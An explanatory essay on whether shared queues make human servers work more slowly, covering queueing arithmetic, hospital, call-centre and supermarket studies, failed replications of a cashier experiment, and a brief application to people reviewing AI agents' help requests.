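# Do people work less carefully when they share a queue? Queue pooling, accountability and the human review of AI agents' requests

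## Shared and separate queues, and what it means to be accountable for a request

Queueing theory is the mathematical study of waiting lines, such as callers waiting for an operator or patients waiting for a doctor. When several people do the same job, each can have a separate line, or they can all draw from a single one. Operations researchers call merging separate lines "queue pooling", and their standard result is that it shortens the average wait without extra staff.

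People do not always behave as that result requires. In *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling*, Song, Tucker and Murrell (2013) studied an emergency department in northern California that had switched from one shared line of waiting patients to a separate line for each doctor. Patients waited less after the switch, although the standard account predicts that they would wait longer. Their whole stay in the department fell by 17% on average, according to the paper's later journal version. Researchers have since found slower work in shared queues elsewhere, but they have not agreed on the reason.

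A *server* is a person who handles requests, such as a doctor, a cashier or a call agent. A *pooled queue* is one line of requests from which any of several servers may take the next, while a *dedicated queue* belongs to one server. *Service time* is the time a server spends on a request, and *waiting time* is the time before a server starts on it. *Utilisation* is the share of time that servers are busy. In an emergency department, *length of stay* is waiting time plus service time, measured from a patient's arrival to discharge or to the request for a hospital bed.

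### Why a shared line shortens the wait

The advantage of a pooled queue is that no server is idle while a customer is waiting (Sunar, Tu and Ziya, 2021). When each server has a separate line, one can be idle while a request waits in another server's line.

Suppose two servers are each busy 80% of the time. Requests arrive at random. Service times average one unit (say, ten minutes) and follow an exponential distribution, so many jobs are short and a few are very long. With separate queues, each request joins one at random and cannot switch.

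The lecture notes *Multi-machine systems* calculate the mean wait by multiplying the probability that a request has to wait by the average wait of the requests that do. With separate lines, a new request finds its server busy with probability u, the utilisation, which is 80% here. Requests that have to wait do so for an average of 1/(1 − u), or 5 units. The mean wait across all requests is therefore u/(1 − u), or 4 units.

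With a shared line, a request waits only if both servers are busy, which has a probability of 2u²/(1 + u), or about 71%. Because two servers now work through the same line, the requests that do wait are held for half as long on average, 1/(2(1 − u)), or 2.5 units. Multiplying the two gives the average wait across all requests, u²/(1 − u²), which is 0.64/0.36, or about 1.78 units.

| Two servers, each 80% busy | Separate lines | Shared line |
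|---|---|---|
| Chance of having to wait | 80% | 71% |
| Mean wait of those who wait | 5 units | 2.5 units |
| Mean wait over all requests | 4 units | 1.78 units |
| Mean total time, service included | 5 units | 2.78 units |

With separate lines, each server is idle 20% of the time and has at least one request waiting, behind the one in hand, 64% of the time. So for about a quarter of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.64), one server is idle while a request waits for the other. Pooling removes this overlap. Each server is still idle for a fifth of the day, but only when no request is waiting.

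Pooling saves more time when the load is higher. At 90% utilisation, the mean wait is 9 units with separate lines and 4.26 with a shared one, so pooling saves 4.7 units, compared with 2.2 in the earlier example. However, the ratio of the separate wait to the shared wait falls slowly towards two as the load rises. More servers on the shared line shorten the wait further, with diminishing returns. At the same 90% utilisation, the notes give a mean wait of 1.53 units for five servers and 0.28 for twenty.

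The benefit of pooling also depends on variability. Cattani and Schmidt (2005), in *The Pooling Principle*, a teaching note for business students, use the example of a polling place with one booth for Republicans and one for Democrats. If a voter arrived at each booth exactly once a minute and took exactly 45 seconds, nobody would wait, and merging the lines would achieve nothing. If arrivals and voting times vary at random around those averages, voters wait an average of 2.25 minutes in separate lines and about one minute in a shared line. Cattani and Schmidt also observe that customers at McDonald's, which keeps a line for each till, can recover part of the benefit by switching to a shorter line. Requests can't switch in this way once a manager has assigned them to someone's list.

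### The assumption about service time

All of these numbers hold only if a request takes the same time to handle whichever way the queue is arranged. Cattani and Schmidt state this assumption explicitly: any individual voter takes as long in the merged line as in the separate one. They add that it might fail, since each poll worker would now have to handle both kinds of ballot.

Smith and Whitt (1981), in *Resource Sharing For Efficiency in Traffic Systems*, gave the first proofs that combining systems is beneficial in two basic cases. Engineers had taken the benefit for granted and often assumed that somebody had already proved it. The theorems require the systems to have the same distribution of service times before pooling, a condition Smith and Whitt call crucial. *Multi-machine systems* shows how pooling can increase delays when this condition fails. Suppose two machines each handle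 their own type of job and are each busy 80% of the time, but one type takes ten times as long as the other. Pooling then raises the mean total time from 5.0 units to 6.4, because both machines can get stuck on big jobs while many small ones wait.

Smith and Whitt's condition is about differences between the jobs. The emergency department raises a different problem, that the same job may take longer *because* the queue is shared. This would be odd for a machine but is quite plausible for people. Rothkopf and Rech (1987), in *Perspectives on Queues*, warned that combining queues of people might lengthen service times, and complained that nobody had published a before-and-after study. Decades later Wang and Zhou, in *Impact of Queue Configuration on Service Time*, a study of supermarket checkouts, wrote that most widely used models still treat the speed of service as fixed from outside, an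 assumption they call "problematic for human servers".

The lesson is still taught without qualification. *Pooled vs. Separate Queues* (2026), a tutorial built on the same two-server case, calls pooling "always better". That is correct under the tutorial's assumptions, but whether it holds for a group of doctors or cashiers depends on how a shared line affects the way they work.

### Accountability for the queue and accountability for the case

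Most obviously, sharing a queue changes who has to answer for the requests in it. There are two kinds of accountability, and a person can have one without the other. *Accountability for the case* means being answerable for a request one is handling or has already decided, and *accountability for the queue* means being answerable for requests that are still waiting.

The California department shows the difference. Before the change, patients went back to the waiting room after a triage nurse had judged how urgent their condition was. When a bed came free, the nurse put the next patient in it and only then assigned a doctor by *round robin*, a fixed order that ignores how much work each doctor has. That doctor was then fully responsible for the patient's history, drugs and tests, even after asking a colleague for advice. No doctor was responsible for the people still in the waiting room. One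 physician told Song and colleagues that he had had "no control or responsibility" over getting the next patient into an empty bed.

The triage nurse managed the waiting room, but she could do little to shorten the wait, since a bed came free only when a doctor finished with the patient in it. The doctors could shorten it but had no particular duty to do so. After the change, the nurse assigned each patient to a doctor at triage, before the wait began. Doctors had already been fully accountable for each case, and now they were accountable for the queue as well.

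When people share a queue, no one in particular is accountable for the queue as a whole unless someone deliberately restores that accountability. People can still be accountable for each case they handle, provided that a record shows who handled what. Evidence that people work more slowly when no one in particular is accountable for the queue therefore does not by itself show that they are irresponsible or neglect the person they are serving.

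### Ownership, social loafing and foot-dragging

Accountability is about who can call whom to account. It is separate from how servers feel about the requests and what they do when nobody is watching, which researchers have described using three main ideas.

*Ownership* is a server's feeling that a customer or request is theirs to look after. A waiter with his own tables keeps an eye on a couple who have just sat down at one of them, even before he takes their order. Ownership can be wide or narrow. *Pooling Queues with Strategic Servers* (Armony, Roels and Song, 2021) presents a mathematical model in which servers may care about how long their customers spend being served and how long they wait. *When Several Queues Are Better Than One*, an INSEAD Knowledge article by the same researchers, explains that some servers care only about the customer they are serving, while others also care about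 the customers still to come. This distinction resembles the one between accountability for a case and accountability for a queue, but ownership is a feeling and accountability is a duty. A doctor can be formally accountable for a waiting patient and feel no concern, or worry about a whole waiting room that is officially someone else's responsibility.

*Social loafing* means putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. Latane, Williams and Harkins (1979) coined the term in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, after two experiments in which people clapped and shouted less hard in groups than by themselves. In a shared queue, a cashier can loaf by scanning a little more slowly, which leaves more of the line for the cashier beside her. This works only if slowing down reduces her share of the work.

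*Foot-dragging* means keeping a finished case open to look busy and avoid new work. Chan (2014), in *Teamwork and Moral Hazard among Emergency Department Physicians*, used the term for doctors who kept patients longer than necessary so that a triage nurse would see a full list and send the next patient to someone else. He distinguishes it from free-riding, in which a doctor waits for a colleague to pick up the next patient first. Foot-dragging can happen without a shared queue, but only if whoever assigns the work judges by appearances who has room for more. Under a strict round robin, workers gain nothing by it because the next request comes however busy they look.

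The remedy depends on the cause. If people loaf, measuring each person's output might be enough, and the queue can stay as it is. If they drag their feet, the assignment rule or what the assigner can see needs to change. Giving each server a separate queue seems the natural remedy only if people lack a sense of ownership over waiting requests, and even then there may be easier ways to create it.

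### Where the views part

Hardly anyone disputes the arithmetic of pooling. The disagreements are about people, and they come down to four questions.

In the two-server example, people could work a few per cent more slowly in the shared line and requests would still get through sooner than with separate lines. A big enough slowdown would cancel the gain. To judge whether pooling helps, we therefore need to know how much people slow down, not just that they do, and compare that with the time pooling saves, which varies with the load and the number of servers.

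It is hard to settle why people worked faster under separate queues. The 2013 working paper on the California study attributed the difference to reduced social loafing, but the journal version attributed it to ownership. Wang and Zhou argue that loafing cannot explain the hospital result, because under round robin a doctor's share of the patients did not depend on speed. *Queue Configurations and Operational Performance* (Song, Armony and Roels, 2024) tested another possible cause, *queue-length awareness*, which is how accurately a server knows how much work is waiting. People who underestimate their load may see no reason to hurry.

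Most of the studies measure time, because computer systems record it, but speed alone doesn't show how carefully someone worked. Care, meaning the attention a server gives to a case, shows up in errors caught and in outcomes. A doctor who spends an extra ten minutes on a patient may be stalling or thinking, and a server who feels the pressure of having their own queue might work faster by skipping steps.

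These findings may also apply to people who review the work of AI agents. An AI agent is a program that carries out a task of many steps, and it may stop along the way to ask a human a question or propose an action. Such a question or proposal is a *help request*, and the person who answers or approves it is a *reviewer*. Like the hospital, an organisation that runs many agents can send every request to one team or give each reviewer particular agents to look after. A slow answer delays the agent, but a careless approval lets a bad action go ahead, so care matters more here than speed. *Lean back or lean in*, a study of teams made up of humans and robots, identifies loafing as likely when nobody can attribute the outcome of a task to a particular member of the group. A log that names the reviewer behind each approval would remove that condition for decided requests, but it would not make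 anyone answerable for requests that no reviewer has opened.

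## The case for one shared queue, and what splitting it costs a call centre

The strongest argument for pooling is a theorem by Smith and Whitt. They proved that merging two groups of servers with the same distribution of service times never lengthens the average delay across all requests, even if the groups differ in size and in how busy they are. The result does not depend on the exponential service times of the two-server example, because one of their two methods of proof also covers other patterns of arrivals and service times.

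That method compares the two arrangements request by request. It assumes that both receive the same stream of arrivals, and that the first request to start takes the same time in each, as does the second, and so on. In the shared line, a free server always takes the next request at once, while with separate lines a request may wait even though the other server is free. The hundredth request to start, for example, therefore never starts later in the shared arrangement, and the hundredth completion never comes later either. As a result, the shared system never holds more unfinished requests than the separate lines do.

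The theorem is about the average wait, so some customers can still wait longer after a merger. Suppose one server is busy 40% of the time and the other 90%. With separate lines, their customers wait on average 0.67 and 9 times the mean service time. With a shared line, the average wait is 0.73 times the mean service time for everyone. If the mean service time is ten minutes, the quieter server's customers wait about 40 seconds longer than before, and the busier server's customers wait over 80 minutes less.

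### Fairness and cover for absences

A shared line that runs in order of arrival is also fairer, because nobody starts before someone who came earlier. With separate lines, a person who arrives later can start sooner by landing behind a quick customer. Sharing a line makes very long waits rarer too. With two servers who are each busy 80% of the time, about 10.8% of requests wait more than ten units of time in separate lines, compared with 1.3% in a shared one.

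A shared queue also keeps waits shorter when a server is ill. If ten servers have separate lines, the absent server's customers wait until somebody moves them. If the ten share a line at 80% utilisation and one is absent, utilisation rises to 89% and the mean wait more than triples, from 0.20 units to 0.65. That is still about a sixth of the 4 units that people would wait in separate lines with every server present. Sunar, Tu and Ziya (2021), in *Pooled vs. Dedicated Queues when Customers Are Delay-Sensitive*, cite a more general result from 2017 by Andradóttir and colleagues, who showed that pooling still shortens the average wait when servers can break down.

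Even companies that give customers their own team want some of this cover. By March 2020, when the pandemic closed its offices, T-Mobile, the American phone company, had assigned close-knit teams to specific groups of customers. But when one call centre was overwhelmed, the company usually shifted calls to another, according to Fortune (2020).

### Two kinds of loss that have nothing to do with effort

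Pooling can backfire even when every server works as hard as before. The two best-known ways this happens are not evidence about accountability, so they are best kept separate from the argument about how people behave.

Merging queues can lengthen the average wait when it mixes short and long jobs, as in the earlier example of the two machines. Van Dijk and van der Sluis (2008), in *To Pool or Not to Pool in Call Centers*, considered two agents, one handling one-minute calls and the other ten-minute calls, each busy 83% of the time. Merging their queues raised the mean wait from 4.55 minutes to 6.15. For the short calls, which made up 91% of the total, it rose from 2.5 minutes to 6.15.

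Their analysis splits the effect of pooling into two factors that multiply. The pooling factor is the usual gain from a shared line. The mix factor is the penalty for making service times more variable. For two agents with equal workloads and calls of fixed length, where the long calls last k times as long as the short ones, the pooled wait divided by the separate wait is roughly

(k + 1)²/(4k) × u/(1 + u),

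where u is utilisation. If the calls are the same length, k is 1 and the first term disappears, which leaves the ordinary gain. Pooling always shortens the average wait when k is 5 or less, but may lengthen it above that. Larger groups can absorb more of the penalty. In simulations with k at 10 and agents busy 90% of the time, pooling lengthened the average wait for two groups of five agents, made no difference for two groups of twenty, and shortened it for two groups of fifty. Van Dijk and van der Sluis also found that letting some calls overflow between otherwise separate teams can beat both arrangements.

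The other loss arises when customers can see the queue and decide whether to join it. The classical proof assumes that arrivals don't depend on the state of the queue, but Sunar and colleagues dropped this assumption. A shared queue moves faster, so people join it when they would have turned away from a separate one. If demand exceeds capacity and customers value the service highly, so many join that the average time in the system rises and customers as a whole are worse off. In some of their numerical examples, customers' total benefit fell by more than 95%. *Chasing Tails* (2026), which simulated the same set-up, found that separate queues did better in 61% of scenarios where demand exceeded capacity and in 30% of the others.

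This effect occurs only when customers can see the queue or get an estimate of the delay, and the operator does not use prices or admission rules to limit how many join. It can still occur with a fixed fee, but Sunar and colleagues found that pooling regains its advantage if a planner can set the price to suit each arrangement. The servers in their model are identical and never change speed, so the result cannot explain why a doctor or cashier would work more slowly.

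### How much slower people can work before pooling stops paying

The remaining factor is how fast the servers themselves work. The simulated contact centre in *RehearsalBench* (2026), a test of whether AI can predict the effects of changes to a company, still holds this fixed. It replays the same calls, with the same handling times, under every plan, so moving a call to a different queue can change how long the caller waits but not how long the agent takes.

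If people do slow down in a shared queue, the harm is double. Each request takes longer, and the servers are also busier, so more requests have to wait. Suppose that service takes f times as long in the shared line. Utilisation rises from u to uf, and the mean wait for two servers becomes

f × (uf)²/(1 − (uf)²).

At 80% utilisation, separate lines give a mean wait of 4 units. Setting the formula equal to 4 gives f = 1.106, so two servers sharing a line could take up to 10.6% longer over each call before the average wait reached that of separate lines. For ten servers, the same calculation gives 21.6%.

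| Slowdown that cancels the gain in waiting time | 80% busy | 90% busy |
|---|---|---|
| Two servers | 10.6% | 5.1% |
| Ten servers | 21.6% | 9.8% |
| Upper limit for any number of servers | 25% | 11.1% |

Pooling cannot make up for a slowdown large enough to keep servers busy all the time, because the line would then grow without end. Pooling saves the most time when servers are already very busy, but that is also when a smaller slowdown is enough to reach this limit.

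When the slowdown is below the threshold, the shared line can still have much shorter waits. If ten servers start from 80% utilisation and each work 10% more slowly, the mean wait in a shared line is still only 0.56 units, against 4 with separate lines. Counting service time as well as waiting time barely changes the thresholds at 80% utilisation, which become 10.3% for two servers and 21.4% for ten. A 10% slowdown also takes up 10% more of the staff's working time, even if customers get through sooner.

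### Splitting a pool of 1,000 agents

If a manager splits a shared queue to make staff feel more responsible, the staff must work better to make up for the lost pooling. Jouini, Dallery and Nait-Abdallah (2008), in *Analysis of the Impact of Team-Based Organizations in Call Center Management*, studied how much better, for a call centre modelled on that of Bouygues Telecom, a French phone company.

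Jouini and colleagues start with 1,000 agents who share one line. Calls last five minutes on average, agents are busy 98.5% of the time, and 10% of callers call back. The manager then divides the customers into groups, called portfolios, and gives each group its own team. A customer's calls always go to the same team, and any agent in it may answer. The teams have the same skills and serve the same kinds of customers, so the split neither adds expertise nor separates short calls from long ones. If agents work exactly as before, the only effect is a loss of pooling.

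The standard formula for a shared line gives a mean wait of about 10 seconds in the original centre, 2 minutes 46 seconds if it is split into ten teams of 100, and over 15 minutes if it is split into fifty teams of 20. But surprisingly small increases in speed bring the wait back down.

| Teams | Agents in each | Mean wait at the old speed | Extra speed needed to restore the old wait | Length of a call at that speed |
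|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 s | none | 5 min |
| 10 | 100 | 2 min 46 s | about 7% | 4 min 40 s |
| 20 | 50 | 5 min 51 s | about 13% | 4 min 25 s |
| 50 | 20 | 15 min 23 s | about 27% | 3 min 56 s |

Agents could instead give better answers, so that fewer people call back. If one call in ten leads to another, the centre handles about 1.11 calls for every original problem. With ten teams and no change in speed, the callback rate would have to fall from 10% to about 3% to restore the old wait. With twenty teams, even eliminating callbacks would not be enough, because agents would still be busy 89% of the time and the mean wait would be about 16 seconds. Better answers alone can make up for the longer wait caused by a modest split, but a finer split also requires faster work.

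### Why large teams lose so little

The explanation is that random ups and downs matter less in a big system. If a centre has 100 calls in progress on average, the number typically varies by about 10, or 10%. If it has 10,000, the number varies by about 100, which is only 1%. Managers therefore need spare capacity in proportion to the square root of the load, not to the load itself. van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, write this "square-root rule" as

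s = λ + β√λ,

where s is the number of servers, λ is the average number of them that the work would keep busy, and β sets how generous the margin is.

The original Bouygues pool has 1,000 agents for a load of 985, a margin of 15 spare agents. By the same rule, a team of 100 needs a margin of nearly 5, so ten teams need about 47 spare agents instead of 15. The extra 32, only about 3% of the workforce, keep the chance of having to wait roughly the same. Keeping the *average wait* the same takes more, about 8 spare agents per team, because an agent comes free every three seconds or so in a busy team of 100 but several times a second in the full pool. The existing agents could provide that larger margin by working 7% faster.

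Splitting a shared queue greatly lengthens waits when the teams are tiny. If ten servers who share a line and are busy 80% of the time were each given a separate line, they would have to work about 2.4 times as fast to keep the mean wait at 0.20 units. The Bouygues result is therefore a good argument that a huge call centre can be split into teams of 50 or 100, but it doesn't support giving each person a separate queue, as the California emergency department did.

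### The gain is an assumption

The 7% from Jouini and colleagues is how much agents' work would have to improve, and they did not measure whether it does. They expect agents to become both faster and more accurate because managers can run a team of limited size better than a crowd of a thousand. That is plausible, since a supervisor can know fifty people, and a team that gives a bad answer will get the customer's angry second call.

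It is also unclear how much responsibility such a split creates. Agents in a team of 100 still share a queue, and none of them is personally accountable for the next caller. If people slacken because they can leave work to others, they may still do so with 99 colleagues. Smaller teams would presumably strengthen any sense of responsibility, but they also raise the improvement needed, from 7% with teams of 100 to 27% with teams of 20. To choose a size, a manager would need to know how agents' speed changes with team size, but the model takes that speed as given.

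Another claimed advantage of the split centre is that it copes better with errors in forecasting the number of calls, but this comes from its faster agents, not from the split. In the original pool, 1.5% more calls than expected would take up all the capacity. Ten teams whose agents work 7% faster are busy only about 92% of the time. If 2% more calls arrive than expected, the teams' mean wait rises to about 19 seconds, while the line in the original pool keeps growing. If the 1,000 pooled agents also worked 7% faster, hardly anyone would wait, and the pool would absorb the same forecasting error more easily than the teams.

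Jouini and colleagues make a better argument in an extension of the model, which adds calls from people who belong to no portfolio. These calls can go to any free agent, which restores some of the lost pooling and makes the team arrangement even more attractive.

Other theorists have tried to explain effort instead of assuming it. *Routing and Staffing when Servers are Strategic* (2014) models servers who choose how fast to work by weighing the effort against the idle time they gain by working faster, so the way a manager assigns calls can affect their speed. But the model only predicts what people would do if they cared about those two things, and it cannot supply the missing measurement.

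### What call centres have measured

A short search found no controlled comparison of call agents' effort in shared and separate queues, so Rothkopf and Rech's 1987 complaint about missing before-and-after studies still seems fair for call centres. There is research on related questions. For example, *The Productivity Spectrum* (Ashkanani, 2023) used call-centre records to examine how workload and overwork affect the time individual agents take. That study is about how busy agents are, which can change in either kind of queue.

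T-Mobile is the nearest thing to a before-and-after case. Its calls used to go at random to thousands of agents, whom the company judged mainly on keeping calls short, according to *T-Mobile capitalizes on real-time feedback in the age of immediacy*, a customer story from the software supplier Medallia. T-Mobile then gave each local market a small dedicated team responsible for that market's profit and loss. Field, the executive in charge of customer care, reported in *How T-Mobile's Team of Experts Reinvented Customer Support* that calls per account on monthly contracts had fallen by 37% and the cost of serving customers by 26%, but the average time spent on each call had risen by 45% since 2016.

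So T-Mobile's agents became slower, the opposite of the speed-up in the table above. Total work may still have fallen. If both figures cover the same calls and the same years, the time spent per account fell to about 91% of what it was (0.63 × 1.45). That fits the other half of the Bouygues argument, that agents who know they will hear from the same customers again take the trouble to solve the problem the first time.

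The T-Mobile case is weak evidence for that, though. The company stopped judging agents on short calls, which would lengthen calls under any kind of queue. It also spent heavily on training and technology and moved away from automated phone menus. T-Mobile chose which figures to publish, and there was no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from dedicated teams. The case does show that call length is a poor measure of whether agents are doing better work, since T-Mobile's calls became longer while their number fell.

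## The view that people slow down when work is shared

If the social-loafing view is right, the same person will take longer over the same job in a shared queue. This prediction is easier to test than the effects of T-Mobile's reorganisation.

The argument has three premises. People find effort unpleasant, so they prefer a comfortable pace to a fast one. In a shared queue, a server who slows down gets less work, because a faster colleague takes the next customer. And nobody can tell whose slowness made the customers wait, so the slow server faces no consequences.

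Suppose two cashiers have 120 customers to serve and normally take a minute over each. One of them starts taking 66 seconds. If she has her own line of 60 customers, she must serve them all herself, and everyone can see that she finishes six minutes after her colleague. If the two share a line, she serves only 57 customers and her colleague serves 63. The last customer leaves about three minutes late, and it is hard to tell why.

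Any of the premises can fail. The second does not hold under round robin, so researchers dispute whether loafing explains what happened in the emergency department. A record of each person's output makes slowness easier to trace. Workers can also loaf with separate lines if customers choose which one to join, because, as Wang and Zhou point out, a slow cashier's line gets longer and newcomers avoid it. They also observe that a cashier can benefit from loafing when nobody is waiting, since whoever finishes first is more likely to get the next customer.

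The idea appeared in queueing research well before there was good evidence for it. Wang and Zhou cite a 1998 model by Gilbert and Weng, in which an agency that pays two self-interested service providers may prefer to give them separate queues. They also cite a 1986 study of courts by Luskin and Luskin, who argued that judges with their own lists of cases are more accountable and therefore quicker, though the estimated effect was not statistically significant.

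### What psychologists know about loafing

After the clapping and shouting experiments of 1979, psychologists looked for loafing in many other tasks. Karau and Williams combined 78 of these studies in a 1993 meta-analysis and judged the effect "moderate in magnitude and generalizable across tasks and subject populations", as quoted in Simply Psychology's *Social Loafing in Psychology*. Psychologists usually call an effect moderate when it is about half a standard deviation, which is noticeable but much smaller than the ordinary differences between people.

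Karau and Williams explained the pattern with their collective effort model, in which people work hard in a group if they expect their own effort to affect a result they value. According to FORRT's *Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)*, an open textbook chapter, effort falls as groups grow because people see their contribution as less noticeable or less necessary.

Working in a group can also make people try harder. A newer meta-analysis, *Together, everyone achieves more-or, less?* (Torka, Mazei and Hüffmeier, 2021), extended the model to cover gains in effort as well as losses. People may try harder in a team because they are competing with the others, or because they think the others depend on them. Psychology therefore gives a reason to expect slower work in shared queues, but studies of queues are needed to find out whether work slows down or speeds up, and by how much.

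### Sliders and simulated cashiers

Shunko, Niederhoff and Rosokha (2018) ran the best-known experiments, reported in *Humans Are Not Machines*. They began with a pilot at volleyball games, switching the ticket sellers between one shared line and a separate line for each seller. According to Purdue University's *In the Queue* (2016), the shared line was so long that the sellers could hardly see it. Any slowdown might therefore have been due to sharing the line or to the sellers' poor view of it.

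The researchers therefore built a simulated shop in which they could change the two separately. They recruited 729 people to act as cashiers, 248 in a laboratory and the rest online, according to Scientific American's *The Science of Getting Through a Checkout Line Faster*. *Replication Report for “Humans Are Not Machines”* (Long and Tong, 2023) describes the task in detail. Each participant was one of four cashiers, and a computer played the other three. A customer's cart held five items priced from $1 to $5, and the participant had to move five sliders to the right prices and submit the cart. Customers arrived every 5.5 seconds on average, and the simulated cashiers took an average of 20 seconds per customer. After two minutes of practice, the participant worked for ten minutes.

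In one version, all the customers stood in a single line, while in the other, each customer joined the shortest of four lines. Participants had either a full or a blocked view of the customers, and received either flat pay or pay that rewarded speed. They could work quite slowly without overwhelming the checkout. Even if a participant took 31 seconds per cart, the line would not have grown indefinitely, because the other three cashiers could handle most of the arrivals.

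With flat pay and a full view, the typical online participant took 15.63 seconds per cart with a separate line and 18.00 seconds, or 15% longer, with a shared one. Separate lines were faster in nearly every variation of the experiment. Participants also slowed down when they could not see the customers, whichever kind of line they had. Paying participants for speed weakened this effect of not seeing customers and could reverse it.

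Shunko and colleagues trace the results to the interdependence of the task and to how noticeable the feedback is. Interdependence is close to loafing. Rosokha told Purdue that some servers "feel less accountability" in a shared line and expect others to pick up the pace. Less noticeable feedback might slow a cashier down even if she doesn't want to leave work to her colleagues. She can watch her own line shrink as she works, but in a shared line the effect of her work is mixed up with everyone else's.

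The experiment may understate the effect of a truly separate queue, because customers joined the shortest line, so a slow participant got fewer of them in both versions. On the other hand, the colleagues were simulated, so they could not resent a participant for working slowly. Elliot Bendoly, a researcher who did not take part, told Scientific American that people often criticise laboratory experiments as artificial, but this one was not far from reality because almost anyone could do a cashier's job.

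### Two failed replications

Long and Tong repeated the central comparison for *A Replication Study of Operations Management Experiments in Management Science* (2023), a project that retested ten prominent papers. They used the version with flat pay and a full view. Two teams recruited people through M-Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, as the original online study had. Each team's sample was more than twice the original size, which should have given at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect as strong as the original.

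| Online experiment | Participants analysed | Separate lines | Shared line | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 113 | 15.63 s | 18.00 s | 0.027 |
| First replication | 246 | 21.72 s | 21.94 s | 0.444 |
| Second replication | 252 | 24.60 s | 24.24 s | 0.430 |

Neither replication found a significant difference, and in the second, people were slightly faster in the shared line. These results seriously weaken the case for the 15% figure, but they don't show that sharing has no effect. Combining the two replications, using the standard errors that Long and Tong report, gives a difference of almost exactly zero, with a margin of about 2.5 seconds either way, or roughly 11% of the time per cart. The replications could therefore easily have missed a slowdown of 5% or even 10%.

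The participants were also slower than the original group, taking about four to nine seconds longer over each cart even though they earned $3 instead of $1.25. Long and Tong infer that the lines were generally longer too, which might have put pressure on everybody. The analysis excluded about a fifth of the people who finished the session because they had not completed a single cart. If they were not trying, this removed the most extreme loafers. The excluded people made up 23% of those assigned to the shared line and 19% of those with separate lines, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

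Because of the pandemic, the teams did not repeat the laboratory version. They also did not test the effects of blocked views or pay for speed, so the evidence for those effects still comes only from the original experiments.

### Feeling unnoticed and feeling unnecessary

Measuring how long people take cannot show whether they slow down for the reasons the theory gives. Shams (2024) looked at what servers believe, using *socialLoafingExperiment__2023-05-31.csv*, the data for an experiment in a University of Auckland dissertation. People in shared queues were more inclined to think that nobody could identify their own effort and that the group could manage without their contribution. Shams concludes that both beliefs can demotivate servers and slow them down.

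These beliefs call for different remedies. A manager can make effort identifiable by recording who served each customer and how long it took. But a server whose work is recorded may still think the line will get served without her, which is usually true in a big team.

In a second experiment (*goal&feedbackExperiment_2023-06-11.csv*), Shams controlled for social loafing and found no significant difference between shared and dedicated queues in how fast people worked or how long they persisted. This is consistent with loafing causing the slowdown, although a non-significant result is weak evidence that the two arrangements are equal. People with dedicated queues still set more specific goals and had a better sense of feedback, which Shams thinks could help them find smarter ways to do the job.

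### Colleagues who will meet again

A person who works for ten minutes beside simulated cashiers has no reputation to protect. Rosokha and Wei (2020), in *Cooperation in Queueing Systems*, studied what happens when the same people share a queue repeatedly. In their model, two servers each choose high or low effort in every period, and each one's pay depends on how many customers the two serve together. A server gains more in that period from low effort, whatever the other does. But when the queue is long enough, both would be better off if both chose high effort. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off.

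Servers who expect to keep working together can escape the dilemma if each works hard only as long as the other does. In two laboratory experiments, Rosokha and Wei found that average effort rose when people expected the interaction to last longer. Some participants gave low effort whatever happened, while others matched what their partner had done.

People who expected a short interaction tried harder when they could see the queue, but those who expected a long interaction tried harder when they could not. A visible queue lets partners settle into working hard only when the queue is long. A brief session among strangers should therefore produce unusually strong loafing, which makes the failed replications more surprising. Results from such sessions may also overstate how much people would loaf in a stable team.

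### A supermarket in Shanghai

Wang and Zhou studied real cashiers at a supermarket where checkout lines leading to one till alternated with lines leading to a pair of tills. The managers had chosen this layout mainly to save space, and they assigned cashiers to tills at random for each shift. Handrails made it hard for customers to switch lines. Research assistants watched security video from two days in June 2014 and noted when each customer arrived and left. Wang and Zhou matched these times with the till records to get data on 4,305 transactions, including the contents of each basket and the number of people waiting when the cashier began.

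On a plain average, serving a customer took 76.4 seconds at a till with its own line and 80.1 seconds at one that shared a line, a difference of just under 5%. The baskets were similar. But the shared lines were longer, with 1.62 people waiting on average against 1.31, presumably because some shoppers knew that these lines moved faster, and service was quicker when more people were waiting. In separate lines, the first person waiting cut the service time by about 8%, the second by 6.5% and the third by 4.6%. This may be partly because customers have more time to get their money ready and unload their trolleys while they wait.

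Wang and Zhou made the comparison twice to separate the effect of sharing from the effect of a longer line. Both times they adjusted for the basket, the method of payment, the cashier, the till and the hour. In the first comparison they also held the number of people waiting constant, and service took 10.7% longer in shared lines. In the second they let that number vary as it did in the shop, so the estimate included any speed-up from shared lines being longer, and service took 6.86% longer. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals of about 4% to 17% and 2% to 12%, but they hardly changed when Wang and Zhou included only cashiers who had worked in both kinds of line.

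The shop's pay scheme should have discouraged loafing. Cashiers earned a monthly salary plus a bonus that depended on how many transactions they completed. A cashier with her own line serves the people in it whether she is fast or slow. In a shared line, each customer she reaches first adds to her bonus instead of a colleague's, so she has an extra reason to hurry. Wang and Zhou call this the competition effect. The 10.7% slowdown they found is what remained after competition had offset part of it, so cashiers on a flat wage should slow down even more. That prediction is hard to reconcile with the replications of the slider experiment, which used flat pay and found no slowdown.

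To pay the bonus, the shop also had to count each cashier's transactions, so slow work was not anonymous. If this was loafing, it depended more on the second premise, that slower cashiers get less work, than on the third.

Wang and Zhou allowed the effect of sharing to vary with the length of the line, and the 10.7% is their estimate for when nobody is waiting. At the average of 1.39 people waiting, the same calculation gives about 8%, though the change with line length is not statistically significant.

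Wang and Zhou adjusted for each till's usual speed, and a till's place in the layout never changed, so their estimate must come from tills that switched between the shared and separate categories. Tills switched because Wang and Zhou counted a shared line as a separate one whenever only one of its two tills was open. In effect, they compared a till when its partner was open with the same till when its partner was closed. This is a reasonable test of loafing, since a cashier can leave work to a colleague only if there is one. But cashiers might also slow down because they are talking to the colleague at the next till, and the alternating layout doesn't rule out that explanation.

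Customers also chose their own lines, so slower shoppers may have preferred the shared ones. This is less likely because baskets were similar in both kinds of line, but till records do not show how long customers took to find a card or pack a bag.

### What a slowdown of this size does to the wait

In the example of two servers who are each busy 80% of the time, the two estimates lead to very different conclusions.

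| Arrangement | Mean wait | Mean total time, service included |
|---|---|---|
| Separate lines | 4.00 units | 5.00 units |
| Shared line, no slowdown | 1.78 units | 2.78 units |
| Shared line, 6.86% slower | 2.90 units | 3.97 units |
| Shared line, 10.7% slower | 4.02 units | 5.13 units |

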